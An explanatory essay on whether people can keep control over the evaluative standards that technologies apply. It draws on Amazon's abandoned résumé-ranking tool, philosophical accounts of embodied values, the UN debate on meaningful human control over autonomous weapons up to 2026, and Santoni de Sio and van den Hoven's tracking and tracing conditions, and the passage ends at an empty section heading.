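# Whether humans can retain control over the evaluative standards that technology embodies

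## What it means for a technology to embody a standard

An evaluative standard is a norm or criterion for judging whether something has a quality such as being good, bad, acceptable or fair. People have long built such standards into the things they make, and software now applies them at scale when it ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or flags a passer-by on a camera feed as suspicious. Philosophers of technology, engineers and lawyers disagree about whether people can keep authority over these standards, and about whether they should. Part of the debate grew out of concern about autonomous weapons, which led to demands for "meaningful human control". An older part comes from philosophers who think that tools change their users' standards.

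A recruiting tool that Amazon built and later abandoned shows how a technology can embody a standard. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five unnamed people who knew the project, a team at the company began writing programs in 2014 that gave applicants between one and five stars. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company knew that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They gave little weight to common programming skills and favoured verbs more common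 on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Nothing in Dastin's account suggests that anyone at Amazon decided a good engineer was a man. The engineers chose the data and the method, and the criterion followed from those choices. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that a tool that searches for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. But Amazon's tool did not apply a clear and consistent rule. According to Dastin's sources, it also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random by the time Amazon shut it down. Its bias toward men may have been one of its more consistent features.

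### Outputs, use and standards

Someone in Amazon's position could want to control a single output of the system, the decision to use the system, or the standard the system applies.

Amazon's recruiters seem to have had plenty of control over single outputs. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the rankings but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the rankings. On either account, a recruiter who disagreed with a two-star rating could still call the applicant. People also kept control over whether to use the system at all, and executives disbanded the team by the start of 2017 after losing hope in the project. Together, these two powers make up control over operation, which is the power to start, steer, stop or override what a system does in a given case.

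Control over standards is the power to set, understand and revise the criteria that a system applies across cases, and the company had much less of this kind of control. Its engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to "women's" and the other terms they had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still sort candidates in some other discriminatory way. The engineers could correct the symptoms they noticed, but they could not write down what a good applicant was and have the models apply it.

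The power to scrap a system is only a blunt veto over its standard, since scrapping removes the standard along with everything else and puts no other in its place. Overriding a rating comes closer to control over the standard, because the recruiter judges the résumé by her own criteria, but she can do that only for the résumés she reads. One of Dastin's sources described the goal as an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five for hiring. A recruiter using it could reject any of the five but would have no say in how the other 95 were eliminated unless she read them too, and then the tool would save her little work.

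People can also control a standard without reviewing the individual cases it is applied to. A legislature that sets a speed limit controls the standard that roadside cameras enforce, although no legislator looks at any of the photographs.

### Van de Poel's account of embodied values

Amazon's tool applied a standard, but whether it embodied one depends on what embodiment means. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has defined embodiment fairly precisely, first with Peter Kroes in 2014 and then in 2020 for AI systems.

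He begins with an account of value. If a thing is valuable, people have reasons to respond to it favourably, for example to admire a painting because it is beautiful or to use a machine because it is safe. Those reasons have to come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised a vase to a friend has a reason to protect it, but that reason comes from the promise and does not make the vase any better.

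To meet this requirement, Van de Poel holds that an artefact embodies a value if its designers made it for that value and if its proper use is conducive to that value. Proper use means use according to the plan that the designers attach to the artefact. The artefact must also serve the value because its designers made it to. Good intentions are not enough, because they belong to the designers and the product may still be useless. Actual results do not settle the matter either. A fatal crash may come from freak conditions or from misuse, and one such crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe.

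Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* quotes the stock example of the sea dike from van de Poel and Kroes. A dike embodies safety because engineers build it to protect against flooding and it does so. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody that disvalue because nobody designed it for killing. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody the patient's well-being because, although its makers meant it to serve that value, it does not.

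The account distinguishes three kinds of value. The intended value is what the designers aim at. The embodied value is one they aim at and the artefact serves when used properly. The realised value is whatever comes about in actual use. The type of mismatch between them suggests what to fix. If the design is sound but the results are poor, people may only need to use the artefact differently. If the design does not serve its intended value, it has to change. If unforeseen harm appears, the designers may have to aim for another value as well, such as freedom from bias.

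This definition has the slightly awkward result that Amazon's hiring tool did not embody the preference for men that made it notorious. The intended value was finding the best applicants, which the tool failed to serve, much like the pacemaker. Nobody had designed the tool to prefer men, so that preference was only a realised disvalue.

Van de Poel discusses this difficulty using the example of a recommender system that draws people into echo chambers even though its makers only want to serve their customers. He still keeps the condition about intention, because without it the bread knife would embody killing, and every object would embody every use someone might make of it. But he argues that when a harm keeps recurring, designers cannot keep excusing it as unintended. At some point they become obliged to change their design, and a technology that still does the harm fails to embody the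 opposite, positive value.

This seems right as an answer about fault, but it makes "embodied" rather narrow for the question of control, since the standards that most need watching include ones nobody meant to build in. It is safer to say that a system *applies* a standard whenever its outputs follow one, and *embodies* a value only when van de Poel's two conditions hold.

Other critics would drop the appeal to design intentions. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, rejects the idea that technology is neutral but agrees with the philosopher Michael Klenk that we should not look for its values in its designed properties. An inspector who has only the object can rarely tell what its makers intended, and a value that depends on the original design cannot easily shift when people put the object to new uses. Both philosophers turn instead to affordances, the actions that an artefact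 makes possible or more likely. On that approach, a tool that makes recruiters more likely to pass over women has a disvalue, regardless of anyone's intentions. Van de Poel can partly answer the objection about new uses, since he counts a new plan for using an old object as a kind of redesign.

### Technical norms

Unlike a dike, which is a single object, an AI system combines several kinds of components. Van de Poel lists technical artefacts, human agents, institutions, artificial agents and technical norms. By institutions he means rules that people follow through shared expectations, such as the rule that drivers in the Netherlands keep to the right or pay a fine. Artificial agents are programs and robots that act and adapt with some independence. They have no expectations to share, so technical norms regulate them instead. These are coded rules for how the agents behave and interact,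 such as a rule that makes warehouse robots give way to people.

Designers can write technical norms into a system beforehand, or the agents in it can acquire them in operation, from their surroundings or from repeated interaction. In either case, a technical norm embodies a value if human designers made it for that value and if its execution serves the value. A norm that emerges among the agents fails the first condition even when it works well, so here too a standard can be in force that no one designed.

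Van de Poel suggests that designers who want a system to embody a value may do better to work on its norms than on its agents. They might even fix some norms so that learning cannot alter them, because adaptive systems can lose the values their designers put in. On his test, a whole system embodies a value if it serves that value because of the parts that people designed for it, and the remaining parts need not embody it. For example, a company could build fairness into its hiring by requiring a second person to review every rejection, even if the ranking model does not embody fairness. People may therefore have some control over a standard through the procedures around the model.

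### The claim that artefacts are neutral

All of this assumes that an artefact can carry a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes this as apparently the majority view, and adds that one can hold it without treating machines as moral agents. The best-known dissent is Pitt's (2014) *“Guns Don’t Kill, People Kill”; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, in which he holds that only people have values and that artefacts neither have nor contain them.

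As Miller sets out Pitt's argument, if artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts. People cannot do this, so artefacts contain no values, or contain them only trivially. Pitt's example is a set of low overpasses on Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner had claimed that the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who relied on buses to reach the beaches. Pitt asks where on the blueprint the racism is. The blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and neither looks like a value. He grants that engineers' decisions reflect what they care about, but so does every human decision, so he thinks this adds nothing about technology in particular.

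Miller first replies that a value can be present in an artefact without being visible. Low bridges would exclude people so effectively because few would notice. He then argues that people can find values in artefacts by asking what reason there could be for a feature. Bars that divide a city bench into single seats keep homeless people from sleeping there, and it is hard to think of another purpose for them. He answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artefacts are durable, so a value in one can escape the pressures that would change a human practice. Concrete stays in place after opinion changes, and old software outlasts the programmers who understood it.

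The bench is a better example than the bridges, because historians dispute Winner's story and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. Durability matters for control because people have partly lost the power to revise a standard that is hard to remove. Pitt's challenge is stronger against a trained model than against a bridge, because anyone can read a height off a drawing, but a preference for men does not appear as a line in a model that handles 50,000 terms. Amazon did discover the preference, however, and a tester can look for one in a model's behaviour by changing a single word in a résumé and comparing the scores.

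Even if Pitt is right, the problem of control remains. If values belong only to the people who make and use a tool, some of those people should be able to state the criterion behind applicants' star ratings, but at Amazon that criterion came from the data. Pitt also worries that attributing values to machines lets people avoid blame for what they do. Miller answers that arms dealers avoid it just as well by calling their products neutral tools.

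### Descriptive, thick and thin terms

How much of a standard a user can see depends largely on the kind of word the system outputs. Robbins (2020), in *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, borrows a distinction from moral philosophy to sort the labels that an image classifier might produce. "A man with a black bag" is descriptive because it reports a state of affairs that someone can check. "Suspicious" is a thick term, which both describes and evaluates. It suggests certain conduct, perhaps loitering with a covered face, and also condemns. "Bad" is a thin term, which evaluates the man but describes almost nothing about him. Philosophers still dispute how description and evaluation combine in thick terms, as Vayrynen (2016) explains in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, but the rough division is enough here.

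Amazon's star ratings ranked an applicant with two stars below one with four but didn't show why, so a recruiter could disagree with the verdict without learning what standard had produced it. A source told Dastin that a much reduced version of the engine was later used for chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles. This surviving task was descriptive, and a clerk can verify whether two profiles belong to the same person.

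Robbins thinks that when machines apply evaluative labels, people lose control over both individual decisions and "what descriptive content grounds evaluative classifications". The second kind of control is control over standards. He concludes that machines should not evaluate at all.

### Whether people can and whether they should

That conclusion is about what people ought to do, and it needs different support from a claim about what they are able to do. Whether people can keep control over standards depends on facts about how far engineers can inspect and correct a model, how well supervisors notice its errors, and who has the authority to change it. The answer can differ from the answer to the moral question of whether they should keep control.

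A person might think that recruiters can write their own hiring criteria but that applicants would be worse off if they did. Employers have long hoped to rely less on recruiters' subjective opinions, as Dastin notes, and the male dominance reflected in Amazon's data arose in an industry where people did the hiring. Another person might be sure that people should set the criteria but doubt that they can once a model weighs tens of thousands of terms. For that person, the moral question becomes whether anyone should run such a system, and the only control left is over its operation. Amazon used that control when it closed the project. It then formed a new team, one source said, to try automated screening again with a focus on diversity. In van de Poel's terms, that focus settled the next system's intended value but left its embodied value open.

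## How human control became a demand in the debate on autonomous weapons

The best-known demand for human control over machines came from people worried about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can find, select and attack targets without further human involvement. A commander cannot take back an attack on the wrong target the way Amazon's executives could close their hiring project after it failed.

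In April 2013, the small British disarmament group Article 36, which Richard Moyes helped to run, published *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*. British ministers had said that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that this promise meant little until they explained what kind of control they had in mind, and it called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks.

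*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an April 2016 briefing paper for diplomats by Moyes and Heather Roff, derives the demand from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts her, without understanding what is going on, does not really control anything. The word "meaningful" mainly indicates that governments still have to agree on what control requires.

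Their own proposal treats technology as a tool for turning a user's intention into an outcome. To control a weapon, people need it to be predictable, reliable and transparent. They also need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon itself and the place where it will operate. Someone has to act while that information is current and be able to intervene in time, and someone has to be accountable for the result. A commander can therefore lose control of a reliable weapon if it operates over so wide an area or for so long that the commander no longer knows what it will encounter.

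Roff and Moyes argue that humans must control each individual attack. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to take constant care to spare civilians, and they infer that a person must exercise legal judgement for every attack. In their view, a general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks within it just by approving it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to another without a human order. They concede that the law does not settle how large an attack can be. One attack may involve many strikes on many objects, and they want to require human control partly to prevent states from stretching the term until a single order could cover a whole region.

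### Control or judgement

The slightly older American formula comes from Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve each target, but senior officials must review many autonomous systems before development and again before fielding.

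In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, American officials explained why they preferred "judgment" to "control". An operator might control every function of a weapon yet exercise no judgment, if he only pressed a button whenever the computer recommended a strike. Roff and Moyes had used nearly the same example to show what does not count as control, so the two sides agree that such an operator's role is inadequate. They disagree about how much each government should decide for itself. The American officials called "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the mission. They also argued that automation can help a weapon carry out its commander's intention more faithfully.

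The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which drafted successive versions of a "rolling text". According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 draft included a ban on using such weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025.

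By December 2025 the ban was gone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as "needed to ensure" that the weapons comply with international law. States "should" secure it through measures such as a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The phrase combines the American word, "judgement", with the campaigners' word, "control", and "context-appropriate" leaves the amount open much as "appropriate" does. The text also treats control as a means to legal compliance, so it does little to address the objection that machines should not decide to kill even when they follow the law.

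The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That day Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", presumably because a state could otherwise claim that an automatic safeguard counts as control. The campaigners seem to have lost this point, since Turkey's delegate refers to "control and human judgment" in an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing session. The delegate adds that the words create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its forms, and Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs (United Nations, transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

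The Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries had supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the mandate. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, delegates were considering a proposal at around two in the morning to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

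The parties now have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks its supporters must now look for one elsewhere. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. For now, each government decides how much control is enough. Those who want more, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, still use the older phrase. It appears in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference.

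### The case for keeping people in control

Some supporters of human control argue that machines cannot apply the laws of war. Under those laws, commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. A sensor may detect a man with a rifle, but the law protects him once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. An object's status can also change before a weapon strikes, as when a civilian bus carries troops for a day and then goes back to carrying passengers. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations.

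Better sensors could weaken this argument, and Russia already claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. But sensors will not help much with proportionality. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the law leaves a commander to weigh them. A programmer could assign numbers to both, but she would then be making the judgement herself, in advance and without knowing the case.

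Others hold that delegating a killing is wrong even if the machine makes no mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because they lack morality and mortality. On this view, an autonomous weapon violates its victim's dignity because nobody has considered whether this person should die, and the machine cannot understand what the victim loses or show mercy.

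An obvious objection is that an artillery shell does not consider its victims either, and the gunner may never learn who they were. Defenders can answer that the gunner at least decided to fire at that place and could have refused. This answer is fair, but it moves the requirement from the weapon to the person using it. Defenders then have to say how specifically she must choose the target. She might choose a particular person, a particular building, or anyone within forty square miles who fits a description. The argument seems strong against the last of these and weaker against the others, and it hardly applies to a weapon that attacks unmanned radars.

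The third argument concerns blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can foresee and control what it does. A machine that learns from its surroundings can acquire rules that neither of them wrote or could have predicted. If it then causes harm, no one has had enough control over it to deserve the blame.

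Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose badly, and it made this choice on its own. The commanding officer sent it out but did not pick the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so punishing it would achieve nothing. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

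Roff and Moyes think that much of this puzzle arises when people treat weapons as agents instead of tools. If the law requires a person to control each attack, it already identifies who must answer for it. They mention Roff's comparison with the marine mammals that navies train to find mines, where an officer who trains or handles an animal badly can be guilty of dereliction of duty. But they also report that international law has no framework for prosecuting recklessness during hostilities.

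The UN group's draft holds people responsible "at all times", because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This requirement can ensure that there is always someone to charge, but Sparrow was concerned with fairness, and the requirement cannot make it fair to charge an officer who had no way of foreseeing what the weapon would do. His argument therefore depends on the weapon being unpredictable, so it applies much more to a weapon that learns in the field than to one that follows a fixed and well-tested rule.

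### Amoroso and Tamburrini's model

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini turn these three arguments into three roles that they say a person must always fill. As a "fail-safe actor", she helps to prevent a malfunction from ending in an unlawful attack. As an "accountability attractor", she meets the legal conditions for someone to be held responsible. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

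The roles stay the same for every weapon, but the amount of control needed to fill them varies. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt the roboticist Noel Sharkey's scale of human control, which runs from most to least. At the first level, a person deliberates about the target before every attack. Next, a program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them. Below that, the program picks a target and a person must approve it, or has only a short time to veto it. At the lowest level, the program picks the target and attacks with no human involvement.

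Where a weapon belongs on the scale depends on what it attacks, where it operates and how it works. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is a natural candidate for a human veto alone, because it attacks objects in a small, well-understood space, and a sailor who had to deliberate over each missile would be too late. None of these reasons applies to a drone that searches a town for fighters, and if the drone also learns as it flies, nobody can be sure how it will behave.

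Because people know so little about how these weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini make the stricter levels the default. States may allow less control only for exceptions they have listed in an international agreement. This is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to loosen control. If states cannot agree on an exception, the strict rule stays in place. But states would first have to accept the default, and after November 2026 that seems unlikely to happen soon.

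Their model defines "meaningful" much more precisely without requiring the same supervision of every weapon. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven's broader theory also allows control to take different forms. It requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its effects trace back to a person. Merel Ekelhof, by contrast, objects that focusing on the final decision to attack overlooks the control that armed forces exercise while planning the attack.

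Even near its strict end, though, the scale measures only who picks the target in each case. When an officer chooses from a program's list, somebody else has set the criterion for that list. She never sees the objects that the program left out, much as Amazon's recruiter would not see the other 95 résumés, and civilian objects that it wrongly included appear to her as candidates.

### Who writes the target profile

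An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, the set of features that triggers a strike. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area and dives at radar transmitters whose signals match its profile. An officer decides where and when to launch it, but engineers and planners have already decided which signals it will attack.

The legal standard for targets is evaluative. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A sensor cannot measure either condition, so the weapon's target profile substitutes something measurable, such as a radar pulse or the shape of a tank. Whoever writes the profile controls the standard used in place of the legal one in every later attack. An officer can have full authority over each launch without any control over that standard.

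Diplomats in Geneva came close to drawing the same distinction when they defined autonomous weapons. Under the 2025 draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. At the closing session in September 2026, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, treated writing the criterion and choosing the target as separate acts when he explained how the definition applies to groups of targets. If personnel have themselves identified a particular formation, they have determined the targets, and the weapon falls outside the definition. If they have given the weapon a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack, the weapon is autonomous.

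Some of the proposed safeguards concern the criterion itself. Under the draft, the system must not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Human Rights Watch wanted delegates to keep an assurance that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. The proposals also call on states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies targets, and to reduce unintended bias in its data. These provisions attracted less attention than the phrase about judgement and control, but they bear more directly on who sets the standard. Roff and Moyes had already allowed for such provisions in 2016, when they argued that control begins with design and that operators must be able to understand a system's goals and constraints.

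The Red Cross proposes going further by banning any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person. It would limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It regretted that the 2026 draft contained neither rule. Under such rules, states would decide in advance which criteria no weapon may use, much as a legislature sets a speed limit. The Red Cross also wants people to supervise individual attacks.

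The comparison with civilian systems is limited. A target profile must comply with a body of law that exists independently of the weapon, so a military lawyer can check the profile against that law. Anti-discrimination law restricted how Amazon could hire, but the company had no comparable text that defined a good applicant.

The moral arguments do not fully apply to hiring either. Rejecting a job application may be unfair, but it does not take a life, and an employer can reverse it. The argument from dignity therefore gives much less reason to insist on a human decision in every case. Hiring also raises the question, mostly absent from the weapons debate, of whether the people being judged should have a say in the criteria. Job applicants have some claim to one, whereas nobody expects an army to consult the enemy about its target profiles.

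Machine learning makes the two cases more alike. If engineers train a weapon on images of military vehicles, its profile may exist only as numbers inside a model, as Amazon's standard for a good engineer did. A rule against changes in the field would then preserve a standard that nobody had written down, and a lawyer could check it against the law only by testing how the weapon behaved.

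## The view that systems should respond to human reasons

A lawyer who can check a weapon's standard only by testing the weapon has to know what behaviour to look for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose an answer that also covers cars and hospital robots. They hold that people control a system only if its behaviour varies with the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, a condition they call tracking. Their second condition, tracing, requires that someone who designs or uses the system understand it and know that others may hold her responsible for what it does.

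The two philosophers, who work at Delft University of Technology, wanted a theory that engineers could use. Many diplomats and scholars had by then accepted the phrase "meaningful human control", but designers could not tell from it exactly what to build.

### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from the philosophy of free will. Compatibilists think people can be responsible for choices that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and brain chemistry, if the right kind of process led to those choices. Some other philosophers think people can be responsible only if their choices escape such causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take no side in the wider dispute, but they build on compatibilism because it allows part of the process that makes someone responsible to run through a machine. If responsibility instead required a special human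 power, handing a decision to a machine might always destroy that responsibility.

This view starts from a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. On their account, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires that the process leading to her action be her own and that it respond to reasons. A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of circumstances, it would lead her to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it.

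Someone with agoraphobia lacks guidance control if she sees an injured person in the street and knows that she ought to help, but her phobia stops her from leaving the house. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well, but he fails the other requirement because the process that makes him respond belongs to whoever brainwashed him. To own a process, people have to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly judge them for it. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because she knew what she was relying on.

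Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to tools, following philosophers who argue that thinking can extend into notebooks and instruments. When an officer attacks with an autonomous weapon, the weapon is part of the process that leads to her action. The whole process must then respond to reasons, and somebody must own it.

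### Tracking

This view's account of what responding to reasons could mean for a machine draws on Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Roger Federer close to beating Rafael Nadal in the Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC shows the previous year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serve for the match, switches off and concludes that he is champion. Play resumes and Federer does win. Her belief is true and well grounded, but she doesn't know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

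Nozick excludes lucky beliefs of this kind with two conditions. If P stands for a proposition, such as "Federer is the champion", then a person who knows P must meet both:

- If P were false, she would not believe P.
- If P were true, she would believe P.

These conditions concern what she would believe in other circumstances, as well as what she actually believes. A belief that meets them follows the truth much as the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that the mercury should stay where it is if only the humidity changes, so tracking one thing includes ignoring others.

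Software that tells a military officer whether children are present at a target must report them if they are there and not if they aren't, across the situations in which she might use it. Software that works with probabilities can meet this requirement, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require a system to respond to people's moral reasons in the same way that it responds to facts. If those reasons were different, the system would behave differently. A system that doesn't respond to both is not under meaningful human control, even if it is efficient and gets good results.

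When a system gets good results, people can easily miss its failure to track human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in a snowy field as a wolf. Amazon's hiring models similarly favoured the words "executed" and "captured", which correlated with past hiring but had little to do with skill.

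Tracking also depends on what the users know. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who are unaware of it.

### An automated car at a school crossing

Suppose a town requires cars to stop for children who are waiting to cross, and an automated car stops for a child at a crossing outside a school. One correct stop does not show what the car is responding to. To find out, a tester has to change the facts while the town's reasons stay the same, and then change people's reasons while the facts stay the same.

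| What changes | Tracking holds if the car | Tracking fails if the car |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: nobody is waiting | drives on | stops because it has recognised the school sign |
| Facts: the waiting child has no yellow cap | stops | drives on because the children in its training pictures all wore caps |
| Reasons: the council decides that cars must stop for waiting adults too, and an adult is waiting | now stops | still drives on |
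| Reasons: a child is waiting, but the passenger is late and wants to keep going | still stops | drives on |

The first two changes show the tester whether the car applies the town's standard correctly, and the third shows whether the town can revise that standard. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and rules around a machine as parts of the system, so it would presumably be enough for the manufacturer to update the software in time after a council vote. If nobody could update the car, it would fail the third test even if it stopped for every child and so passed the first two.

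The car is right to ignore the reason of the passenger in the last row. The definition requires only that a system track the reasons of some relevant human beings, who may be its designers, operators or legislators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people must settle case by case whose reasons count, which is partly a political matter. For cars, they suggest the system should always follow the official traffic rules and sometimes the unwritten customs of the road, but probably not one driver's private interpretation of either. The required sensitivity also varies. For example, a care robot should respond more to signs of distress than a robot in a shop should.

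Engineers can also satisfy the condition by changing a system's surroundings. If a town gives automated cars their own lanes, away from pedestrians and cyclists, a car that cannot deal safely with children may still be under control because it won't encounter any. Much of that control comes from the road layout and lasts only as long as the lanes stay separate.

### Tracing

The second condition develops Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of ownership. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when she hits someone, but she is still responsible, because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. Responsibility for the accident traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, it would trace back to him instead.

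Responsibility can also trace back to whoever arranged the choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use an example from the philosophical literature in which a captain tells a man named Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to have them all shot if he refuses. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility lies with the captain, who gave Jim only terrible options.

Responsibility for what an automated system does is usually shared by several people. A pilot normally defers to a collision avoidance system in an emergency that lasts a fraction of a second, so she should check beforehand, or have others check, whether the cockpit will allow her to do what she ought to do. She can't inspect everything herself and has to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them does the work badly, responsibility for a crash may trace back to that person. Designers must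 not make it unduly difficult for users to check the system.

Under this condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements. She must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. She must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge her for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon because of poor training. Nobody then meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap even though everyone meant well.

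Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a hiring case in which human sign-off means little. Herbert, an executive, rejects a candidate named April because an accredited program recommended it. The program is biased against Black women, but it gives no explanations and Herbert has good grounds to trust it. Others can hardly blame him for discrimination he could not detect. He also cannot explain why April was rejected, and the rejection reveals nothing about his own values. To meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition, the company would need someone else who could find out how the program treats candidates and who knew she would have to answer for it.

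An explanation with each recommendation might help Herbert, but Kozlovski quotes a 2024 book in which Santoni de Sio calls explainability neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. Kozlovski also notes that the theory deliberately leaves open whether the responsible person needs expert knowledge of the system's inner logic or only a good idea of how it usually behaves. This omission matters greatly for control over standards. Amazon's engineers knew roughly how their models behaved but still could not say what criteria the models used to identify a good applicant.

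### People in the loop

Engineers say that a person is "in the loop" when a system cannot act without her approval or when she can step in to stop it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that this is not enough. She may be able to influence one part of the process while the morally important part lies elsewhere. She may have too little information or too few options, like an operator who only presses a button when a computer prompts her. Even if her actions make a real difference, she may misjudge what the machine can do or be unable to react properly under pressure. In 2018, a car that Uber was testing on public roads killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, even though a test driver was on board. Kozlovski writes that a company cannot achieve tracing by arbitrarily naming such a driver as the responsible person. The company has to train her for the role and design the car so that she can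 fulfil it.

Someone also does not always have to be in the loop. A legislature is not present at the roadside cameras that enforce its speed limit, and the car at the crossing may be under the town's control with no one at the wheel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree on this point with Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons who insists that a human operator decide on each attack shortly before it begins. They agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that commanders can control a weapon by planning carefully before they launch it.

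They are less confident than Roorda that existing NATO procedures are adequate for this. A general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance that the enemy could take over its software, and the training of its crew. Ordering her to consider all this does not make her able to do it. She may also feel less responsible for decisions that a computer has largely made. In 2018 they concluded that the weapons of the time could not track the reasons behind the laws of war when choosing their own targets in complex surroundings, but they left open whether later weapons could.

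### Four design properties

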